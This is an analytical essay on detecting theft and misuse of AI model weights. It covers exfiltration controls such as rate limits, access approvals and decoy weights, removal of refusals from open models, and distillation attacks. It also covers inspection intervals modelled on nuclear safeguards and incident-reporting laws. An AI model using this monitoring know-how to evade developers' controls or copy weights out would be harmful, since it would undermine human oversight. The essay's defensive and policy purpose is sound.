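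Nuclear material accounts eventually revealed the leak at Thorp, but counting files cannot reveal that someone has copied the weights, because the originals are still there. The developer therefore has to record who opened the weights, when, and how much data left its systems afterwards. If nobody recorded this at the time, a later check may find nothing.

### What a thief gains and lacks

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a thief also skips the underlying research, and that the theft could therefore erase years of a country's technological lead.

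Stolen weights, like openly released ones, include the model's trained refusals, which are easy to remove, but not the developer's filters and account checks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that stolen weights pose similar risks to open ones, potentially without any of the mitigations. An open-weight developer can remove dangerous material before publication, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a developer that never planned to publish has less reason to do so.

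According to RAND, a thief who has the weights would still need computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the design the weights fit into. RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. It thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, so lacking it may not delay a thief for long.

The price per word doesn't include the difficulty of obtaining the hardware. The largest closed models may need dozens of specialised chips, as Kimi K3 does. An established technology company can set this up quickly. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face was running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware within a month of the model's release. But Z.ai had published that model for others to use, whereas a thief might have to write or adapt software to run a stolen one.

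No published assessment appears to estimate the length of the delay. The delay probably matters least for the most likely thieves, since a group that can break into a leading AI company can probably also get chips. It matters more for anyone they pass the weights to.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and researchers still describe weight security in terms that RAND introduced in 2024. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill. It also defined five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises as follows.

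| Level | What the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professionals making a moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions |

The claim for SL5 is weaker than the others, because a developer at that level could only "plausibly" say that it would stop such operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a detailed standard for that level, followed in 2026.

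These definitions rank attackers by strength but do not set a detection time. Even if a government knows that a developer meets SL3, it cannot infer from that how long a successful theft might go unnoticed.

### What developers say they can stop

Anthropic began applying its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own and is separate from RAND's. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who do not work for a government.

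Anthropic's full report lists criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies among the attackers the company meant to stop. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. Until that month, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. ASL-3 therefore looks close to RAND's SL3 but covers fewer insiders. Nuclear inspection, by contrast, assumes that the people in charge of the material may be diverting it.

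Anthropic justified leaving out the state programmes by saying that further testing should confirm that Claude Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. That was easier to defend for Opus 4 than for the models Anthropic has built since, which are much better at hacking. Yet the limits were much the same in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack.

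Some developers accept lower security for a model if they think the people it would help most could not steal it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy, apparently Google DeepMind's, that recommends only level 2 security for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rationale is that the groups these models would help most have few resources and are unlikely to be capable of stealing the weights. This does not account for the possibility that a more capable thief will sell or publish them.

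The same policy recommends level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole field must adopt it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic will not commit to this alone, arguing that if careful developers stop to add protections while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has some force, but if every developer makes it, none will be the first to add the protections.

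Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly automate such research as soon as early 2027, but it aims to make its internal systems much more secure by July 2027. In 2025 it suggested that weights might eventually have to stay on networks with no outside connection. By May 2026 it doubted that this was feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

Other companies' security is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues found that some had made no public commitments about it, and a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, said that the level developers actually meet is "not publicly stated anywhere". European law requires providers of the most capable models to protect them from theft (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), but the requirement alone is not evidence of how well they do it.

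### How developers watch for copying

RAND noted that the weights of leading models run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and unusual traffic can trigger a block. Halving the permitted speed doubles the time needed to copy the weights, which gives the developer twice as long to catch the thief.

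This resembles the approach of the Iran negotiators, who limited equipment to gain more warning time. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped they would eventually make it very hard to copy the weights unnoticed, even for an attacker already inside. *Verifying LLM Inference* proposes further checks, meant to make secret copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. These figures are a research goal and do not measure any company's defences.

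Anthropic also requires anyone seeking access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Permission expires automatically, and each request leaves a record, which is the closest equivalent to nuclear material accounting. Automated alerts flag suspicious activity, and in 2024 the company planned to plant fake weights as bait, since nobody should have a legitimate reason to open them.

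The August 2026 document lists ten controls, including a requirement that staff with privileged cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour. That interval applies to logins, and the company does not appear to have published how quickly an alarm should sound if weights are being copied out, or how quickly someone must respond. It also redacted caveats to six of the ten controls without saying which six. The secrecy is reasonable because details would help a thief, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the company would detect a theft in time.

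Alarms can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's biological filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for traffic from outside firms that rate its models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from logging what they would have caught. This fault did not involve the weights, but it lasted eleven months at a company that publishes more than most about its controls.

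### Known leaks and a near miss

RAND knew of at least one leading model that had leaked beyond recovery, and arguably a second, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. It does not say how long either loss took to be discovered or made public. These cases would be a poor guide to secret theft anyway, because posting a model online reveals the loss, and a thief who wants to keep the model private has good reason to stay quiet.

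Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no company appears to have confirmed one since. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a company that discovers a theft has commercial reasons not to disclose it, similar to those it has when a model escapes containment. KQED, a Californian broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that no law in force required AI developers to tell the public about such escapes, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed any.

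The clearest published timing comes from an incident in which nobody took the weights. In April 2026, contractors at outside firms obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview and had access to the model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published on 23 April, apparently describes the same incident. Anthropic's risk report covered the incident in August.

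The fast response worked because the model was still on servers that Anthropic controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, closing the account would not have affected the copy. The two weeks would also have been longer than the published times both for removing a model's refusals and for building a working attack with it.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which is called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale.

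Distillation shortens the capability lag but doesn't remove it, because the rival still has to train a different model. It also gives the developer more to detect, since every answer passes through the developer's service. Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack includes roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and a real improvement in a risky ability such as hacking. A thief who copies the weights may never use the service.

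Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as developers vet customers more strictly and make distillation harder.

### What remains after a theft is found

If the developer detects the theft while the data is still being copied, it can block the transfer, and part of a model may be of little use. Once the thief has the whole file, better security can only prevent further thefts. The developer can still alert the government, which may be able to identify the thief, seize the machines or put pressure on a state behind the operation. The developer can also warn likely targets and let them use the same model to find their own weaknesses before the thief does.

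*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a policy that relies partly on such adaptation. According to the policy, automated cyber-defence and changes in society after a theft make costlier security unnecessary for some abilities. But defenders can adapt to a particular theft only if the developer discovers it and tells them.

Recovery is harder to verify for stolen weights than for plutonium. Inspectors can weigh 8 kg of returned plutonium, but nobody can prove that a state kept no copy of a file it returned.

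Once a thief shares stolen weights, the model is as hard to recall as a published one, even if the thief is caught. Bengio and colleagues still consider removing copies from hosting sites a significant barrier to casual misusers. RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. A government that stole weights for its own advantage might have good reason not to share them. Keeping them private would leave more time for diplomacy, but the developer would be less likely to discover the theft without a copy online.

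## What can be seen once weights are out?

Developers announce new open-weight models, so anyone can learn that one exists. It is harder to detect that someone has altered a model, and harder still to detect that someone is using it for harm. Outsiders can't monitor how a model is used on private hardware, so they may not notice misuse until it has caused damage.

| What an observer wants to know | Where the evidence is | Who can see it |
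|---|---|---|
| Whether a dangerous model exists | The published weights, and tests of what they can do | Anyone with the skill and computing power to test them |
| Whether somebody has altered it | Copies uploaded to hosting platforms | The platform and its visitors |
| Whether somebody is using it for harm | Records of the requests a model receives, and victims' computers | The company running the model, the victims and their investigators |

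### Monitoring instead of restricting

The main official American study of open weights is the *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department. NTIA received 332 public comments on what the government should do. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act.

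NTIA described a process in which the government would collect evidence about models and their uses, compare it with thresholds chosen in advance, and act if a risk crossed its threshold, for instance by restricting access to weights. Each risk would have its own warning signs, and some of these could lie outside AI, such as the availability of physical materials that somebody could combine with AI to create a threat. Materials seem a sensible place to look for signs of biological misuse, because a person working in a laboratory needs supplies even if nobody can see how they are using a model.

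NTIA decided against restricting weights mainly because a ban would prevent researchers and officials from learning about the models. It acknowledged that, under this approach, the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release. It therefore wanted officials to track the capability lag, which it called the "policymaking runway", and to treat closed models as an early sign of what open-weight models would soon be able to do.

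NTIA also wrote that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Part of that capacity now exists, although President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the study in January 2025. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot released it. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, says the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 before its weights were available.

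NIST has also reviewed how organisations monitor AI systems after deployment and what makes this difficult. CAISI has agreed to support testing of AI products that federal agencies are considering buying. Both efforts are useful, but they mostly help officials judge what a model can do or how it behaves with known users. Officials learn little from them about what unknown users do with downloaded weights. The government also does not appear to have published the thresholds that would trigger a response, which were central to NTIA's plan.

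Testing covers only a small share of the models available. The UK AI Security Institute chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they looked likely to lead open-weight models in hacking ability when they came out. That is a reasonable use of limited staff, but it leaves out most weaker models, including any that somebody later makes more dangerous.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued that officials should judge Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail American ones. A Chinese translation of its report, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), includes a proposal that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of every major release. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 took a week. A 72-hour assessment would warn defenders earlier, but it would not stop anyone from obtaining weights that were already public.

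### A database refreshed twice a day

Krawec proposes building a system for AI similar to the IAEA's Open Source Information System, which follows public information about nuclear programmes. The IAEA's system searches the web for chosen keywords and collects news, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles, social media posts, photographs, video and sound recordings. New items arrive twice a day.

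The software labels each item with details such as the country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production, and predicts its relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard the items and correct the labels. According to Krawec, each analyst is responsible for a set of countries and may spend five minutes to an hour a day on this work. The agency uses the results in its yearly reviews of each state's nuclear programme.

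Krawec's AI version would collect model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, patent filings, social media posts and shipping data on computing hardware. Its labels would include the country, company, model and type of hardware. It would be open to the public, unlike the IAEA's internal system.

Such a database could quickly record a new open-weight release, a paper describing an unexpected ability, or a news report of an attack. It might also include an altered model if the uploader advertised it. Somebody studying a particular model could then find its release date, test results and reported incidents in one place.

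The database could detect only what someone had made public. If a criminal alters a model in private and the victim reports an attack three months later, the database might record the attack within a day of the report, but still three months late. The twice-daily refresh limits only the delay between publication and collection. Krawec accepts that coverage would be incomplete.

The IAEA can also check public information against what states declare and what inspectors find. Krawec similarly recommends combining public information about AI with voluntary disclosures by developers and measurements or inspections by outsiders. A public database could start without those sources, but analysts would have less to compare it with. They might be unable to tell whether a social media boast about an altered model was true.

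### Finding altered models

Hosting platforms have the best view of altered models that people choose to share. They can see who uploaded a file, how the uploader described it and how often people download it. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model was receiving more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026). Download counts do not show what people did with the model or how many further copies they made.

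Platforms can enforce their rules most easily when an uploader states a harmful purpose, as with the altered GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed. The count of altered models on the site also relied on labels, so it excludes any that uploaders did not label. To check what an unlabelled model does, somebody has to run it and ask it questions.

That is difficult at the scale of Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Casper's group, which includes a Hugging Face researcher, notes that platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break their rules. It lists evaluating thousands of models as one of 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open weights. Altering each model to test how dangerous it could become takes even more computing power.

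Automatic scanning already works for a different problem, finding security flaws that threaten the person who downloads a model. Özcan and colleagues describe a commercial scanner, connected to Hugging Face, that looks for problems such as hidden backdoors and has helped find security flaws in thousands of models. A model without these flaws could still give dangerous answers to anyone who asked, so a clean scan is not evidence that its refusals are intact.

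Three more of the 16 problems concern tracing a model's origin. Developers can build a hidden identifying pattern, called a watermark, into a model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that common changes to a model can make current watermarks undetectable. People who make these changes may not be trying to hide anything, so a missing watermark is weak evidence of bad intent.

Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to tell whether one descends from the other. A single comparison takes little computing power, so this is a practical way to check a specific suspicion. But mapping all the models on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. The methods also mostly assume each model has only one parent, and they become less reliable when somebody deliberately obscures a model's origin.

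The last approach is proof of training, a cryptographic record that a developer could use to show how it trained a model. For example, it might prove that certain dangerous material was left out, without publishing the rest of the data. The calculations currently take too much computing power for large models. Even a more efficient version would mostly help honest developers prove what they had done, and it would not cover changes that others made after release.

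Few developers report working on any of this. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only OpenAI reported testing what its model could do after harmful fine-tuning. None mentioned methods for tracing a model after release. Some may have used such methods without reporting them, but then outsiders couldn't use them.

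Even ordinary commercial use is hard to trace. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They concluded that much of it is hard to track because a company can download, adapt and rename a model, then put it into a product without disclosing its origin. The chairmen have a political interest in stressing American dependence on China, but the technical problems Casper's group describes support this conclusion.

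The committees had advantages that somebody looking for misuse would lack. They requested documents from companies, and Airbnb, DoorDash and the software company Anysphere briefed them. They grouped some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running", which is a realistic aim for companies and government agencies checking their own software, but criminals have no reason to fill in an inventory of theirs.

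### What a developer sees on its own service

When people use a model through its developer's service, the developer can examine their requests and close their accounts. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds suspicious activity through automated tools, its own enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public information. Investigators then try to work out who the user was and what they were doing. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking.

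Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included suspected state-backed groups, criminals and sellers of spyware. The cases involved hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the distillation of Anthropic's models. Anthropic chose them because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. The number of banned accounts includes only those the company found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

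A developer that monitors its service may still be slow to stop misuse. In one of the cases, an attacker used a stolen access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The attacker may have stopped for a reason other than being detected, so Anthropic did not necessarily take three weeks to notice. The case also shows a weakness in checking customers' identities, because the account behind a stolen key belongs to someone who has done nothing wrong.

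A user's intent can also be impossible to determine, even from the whole conversation. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), Anthropic said it could not determine whether the biological research it had interrupted was legitimate. It could still refuse to help without knowing.

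Developers of open-weight models have this control only over people who use the developer's own service. They can watch how people use a new model there before publishing the weights. Moonshot had nearly two weeks to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases partly because developers can look for unexpected uses and change their plans.

### Other companies' computers and private ones

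Many people who use a large open-weight model pay another company to run it. That company can see the requests if it looks, and it may know who is paying. But none of the companies that ran GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI's Firefox experiment intervened. This is only one case, but it suggests that a company that can see misuse won't necessarily act on it.

A cloud provider that rents out whole machines usually sees less. It knows who pays, how much computing they use and how much data enters and leaves. It may not know which model a customer is running, and a drug company's long calculation can look much like one intended to cause harm. Reading customers' data would reveal more, but hospitals, banks and other legitimate users have good reasons to object.

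When somebody runs a model on their own machine, the questions and answers stay there unless they connect it to an outside service. The platform that supplied the file has at most a record of the download. A government could find out how the model was used by searching the machine or through an informant, but it would first need a reason to suspect that person.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, according to Özcan and colleagues. It instead encourages developers to concentrate on safety measures before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on their models. This avoids asking developers for reports they have no means of producing, but leaves everyone without the information those reports would contain.

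### Evidence from the victims

Some misuse leaves evidence with its victims, wherever the model was running. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an attacker broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions in 2026 and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The first breaches came to light on 30 September, and by 6 October the authorities had found 33 internet addresses the attacker had used.

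The American security company CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, as The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported. It identified three models the attacker had used: the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and xAI's Grok 4.6. The public learned this a week after learning of the attacks, which is quick for an investigation of this kind but too late to help customers whose data had already been exposed.

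Identifying a model does not identify the person using it. CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably spoke Chinese and wanted money. The day after its findings came out, police were still examining whether they were looking for one person or an organised group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Investigators used to infer who was behind an attack partly from its sophistication, since only some groups could carry out the most sophisticated ones. Anthropic warns that this is no longer reliable, because AI lets individuals do work that once needed a skilled team.

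The presence of an open-weight model also does not show that the attacker ran it privately. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's models are available through paid services too, and the operators of those services may have records that would help the police. If the attacker ran the models privately, the banks' systems would be among the few places left to look for evidence.

Investigators can study only the attacks that somebody notices. A bank may never discover that an intruder copied its records, and a failed attempt may look like the ordinary scanning that every large company receives. Attacks can also finish before an investigation begins. In one breach that Anthropic describes, a criminal stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. A week-long investigation would come too late to help that victim, but other companies can learn from it what to look for while the same attacker is still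 active.

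## How often would someone have to look?

No schedule of checks could stop someone from removing a published model's refusals, because this takes minutes to days and can be done on a private computer. Regular checks are more useful earlier, while only closed models have a dangerous ability. If open-weight models take four months to catch up, testing closed models monthly would leave defenders about two and a half months to prepare.

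### The timing sum

The rule behind nuclear inspection comes down to a sum. Checks are frequent enough if:

interval between checks + time to analyse the results + response time ≤ time available

Before a model's weights are published or stolen, the time available is the capability lag plus the conversion time. After that, only the conversion time is left.

The whole interval counts because the event may come just after a check, and a thief who knows the schedule can make sure it does. AI companies have little reason to time their releases around a government's tests, so a new model would on average wait only half the interval for its test, but counting the whole interval is the cautious choice.

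The longest interval between checks that would work is the time available minus the time needed for analysis and response. If the result is negative, no frequency of checking is enough, which Cochran argued was the case for the IAEA's checks on plutonium metal.

The sum also assumes that testers find the problem at the first check that could reveal it. If they often miss it, planners should allow for more than one interval.

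### When conversion takes minutes

The Financial Times removed Llama 3.3's refusals in less than ten minutes. Even if an inspector could check every private computer once an hour and understand the results immediately, someone could start just after one check and finish 50 minutes before the next. Continuous monitoring would remove that gap, but someone would have less than ten minutes to understand the alert and act on it.

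GLM-5.3 took between 12 and 48 hours to turn a published Firefox fix into a working attack. A daily check with instant analysis could come too late for the fastest attempt, but would leave at least a day to respond to the slowest. Checking only helps if someone can monitor the computer doing the work.

Continuous monitoring is realistic when a company runs the model itself. When contractors obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview, almost all of the delay came before Anthropic discovered their access, so faster detection would have helped far more than a faster response. Hosting platforms also have a reason to scan new uploads often, because more people can download an altered model each day it stays up.

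When anyone can download a model's weights, the check has to happen before release, on a version modified the way a misuser would modify it. The developer chooses the release date, so the analysis can take as long as necessary. Waiting is a commercial risk, since a rival may release a model first.

### The last days before publication

When a company offers a model as a service before publishing its weights, outsiders have a short period in which to test it. They would need to check when the service launches rather than at regular intervals, and to finish their analysis and response before the weights are published.

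Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after it began offering the model as a service. The British and American institutes took seven of those days for their preliminary assessment, which left four for a response. For Kimi K3.1 Pro the gap was 12 days, so an equally fast assessment would have left five, but AISI's evaluation appeared 34 days after the weights did. The 72-hour assessment that CNAS proposed would have left nine days if it had started when the service opened.

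Even nine days gives officials little time to warn software makers and other likely targets, or to ask the developer to delay publication. The British and American governments can't order a Chinese company to wait, and the developer decides whether there is any gap. A government that wanted to rely on this check would need developers to agree to a minimum gap.

### Four months of lag

Testing closed models gives a government more time to respond. The shortest published estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking is four months, or about 120 days. If a government tests the leading closed models every 30 days and needs 14 days to analyse the results, it has 76 days left to respond. The 30 and 14 days are illustrative, and no government appears to have published such a schedule.

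The table shows how the response time changes with the schedule. The last column assumes 46 days of analysis instead of 14, because AISI published its evaluation 46 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro became available.

| Tests of closed models | Days left after 14 days of analysis | Days left after 46 days of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | 16 | None (16 days late) |
| Every 30 days | 76 | 44 |
| Every 7 days | 99 | 67 |
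| At each release | 106 | 74 |

Switching from monthly to weekly tests saves 23 days. Cutting the analysis from 46 days to 14 saves 32, and doesn't require four times as many tests. A government that already tests monthly may therefore do better to prepare its tests and staff in advance than to test more often. AISI spent some of those 46 days building new simulated networks, which it can reuse.

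Whether 76 days is enough depends on the defenders. In Commey's main scenario, a four-month head start gave them about a 50 percent chance of having protection in place in time. With 76 days, the same formula gives a little over a third. Those rates are assumptions, but the drop illustrates how defenders lose the time testers spend learning about a model.

Testing at each release is the most efficient schedule in the table, because new abilities mostly arrive with new models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, follows this approach. Developers who sign it agree, at a minimum, to complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation,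 a stage of development or a change in who has access to the model. If the lighter tests reveal a problem, the developer investigates more thoroughly.

The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. This forecast could give the EU's AI Office notice before the dangerous model exists, but it helps defenders only if someone shares it with them.

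American state laws come closer to setting a fixed inspection interval. California requires large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. New York will require the same from January 2027, but its state office must agree to any other schedule. A three-month interval would take up most of a four-month lag. However, the summaries can cover unreleased models, so a state could learn of a danger before the measured lag begins.

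### Legal deadlines start at discovery

Several laws and codes also set deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The table compares the deadlines in three sets of rules, based on their texts. The text of California's SB 53 comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the deadlines in New York's RAISE Act come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

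| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it happened, or having enough facts to reasonably believe so | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
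| Stolen weights | Only if death or injury results | Only if death or injury results | 5 days |

Under the EU code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Illinois law also gives developers 72 hours, starting when they have grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its independent audit requirement starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

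These deadlines all start when the developer discovers the misuse, and none of them limits how long discovery can take. If somebody steals weights on 1 June and the developer finds out on 1 July, a report to the AI Office on 6 July meets the EU deadline, even though the thief has had the model for 35 days by then.

The EU code asks developers to look for incidents by following police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and companies that modify their models how to report problems. It doesn't specify how often developers should check these sources. Even a diligent developer may never learn that an altered copy of its open-weight model was used in an attack, in which case no deadline starts.

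The rules differ more in how they treat stolen weights than in how many days they allow for reporting. The EU code covers unauthorised access to the weights or their transfer out of secure storage, whether or not anyone has used them. In California, a theft is a reportable incident only after it has led to death or bodily injury. New York's definition has the same condition, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A government that hears about a theft only after someone is hurt has lost the conversion time. For stolen weights, the EU's five-day deadline is therefore much more useful than New York's 72 hours, even though it is longer.

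The American thresholds also leave out most misuse. Under SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The 2026 attacks on South Korean banks would probably not qualify. Both states also let members of the public report incidents, which could help when the victim knows more than the developer.

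Potential victims may not hear about a report. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. Secrecy protects details that could help an attacker, but it also means a report filed within 72 hours doesn't necessarily give defenders more time.

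The AI Office could eventually use the reports to calculate how long incidents usually go unnoticed, a figure that nobody has published. The EU code requires developers to give the start and end dates of each incident, or their best approximation. The office would also need to record when each developer found out. Regulators could then use the figure to decide how often to check.

### When the time available shrinks

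So far the time available has been a fixed number. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how it could shrink during an agreement between two countries to pause advanced AI development. The model concerns rival governments rather than people who download weights, but its timing condition is similar. If one country secretly resumes work, the other must detect this and restart its own programme before the cheat catches up.

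In Gan's example, the weaker country starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up ideas from the leader. If the leader stops, the ideas gradually run out, so catching up takes longer than six months. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the time is:

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that borrowed ideas close each month, and *u* is the ratio, when the leader stops, of progress from borrowed ideas to progress from the country's own research. If *u* is about 3.9, catching up takes 12 months, twice the original lead.

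During the pause, both countries keep acquiring chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster, even though the visible gap between the two has not changed. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be quick enough at first, but a year into the pause it would detect the cheating only after the country had caught up.

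Gan then asks how much monitoring the two countries would pay for. In the model, inspectors find existing violations at random, at an average rate of *m* per month, so the probability that they find one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The countries need a rate high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk, but they will pay no more than they gain from the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Months the cheat needs to catch up | Average months to a finding, at the lowest rate that deters | Would both countries pay? |
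|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | No |

At the start, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation that succeeds in 12, so they would have only a 32 percent chance of catching it in time. With the values Gan chose, that risk is just enough to make cheating not worthwhile, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time.

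In 1985, the IAEA planned for at least a 90 percent chance of detection. Reaching 90 percent within Gan's 12 months would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and more than three times what either country would pay for. The monitoring schedule can therefore depend more on whether a government wants to deter misuse or reliably catch it than on how much time is available.

In the main example, the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 18.9 months. If a country needs two months to restart its programme, this period falls to 10.9 months. Halving the monitoring costs extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling them rules out an agreement from the start. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A country with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months.

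All of these numbers depend on assumed values. Gan calls the scenario illustrative and writes that no evidence guides some of the values placed on survival and control. The model also treats briefly overtaking the paused leader as a decisive gain, although in the example the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, even if it waited out the whole 36-month pause. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The argument about timing is more robust. If the means of misuse keep growing, inspectors have to look more often even when nothing visible has changed. Gan suggests that the agreement include a detection standard that tightens over time.

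### How past inspectors used remote monitoring

Inspectors can shorten the interval without travelling more if cameras and sensors report to them continuously. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines how often past arms control agreements relied on such monitoring. The three did the analysis at a two-day research event in April 2026, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

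Inspectors working for international institutions used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. Examples of remote monitoring include the IAEA's cameras and the 337 facilities used to detect nuclear tests. The comparison doesn't show what share of either group used remote monitoring, or whether it detected violations sooner. Institutions also tend to oversee agreements among many countries, where constant visits would be impractical, so the difference may come from the type of agreement.

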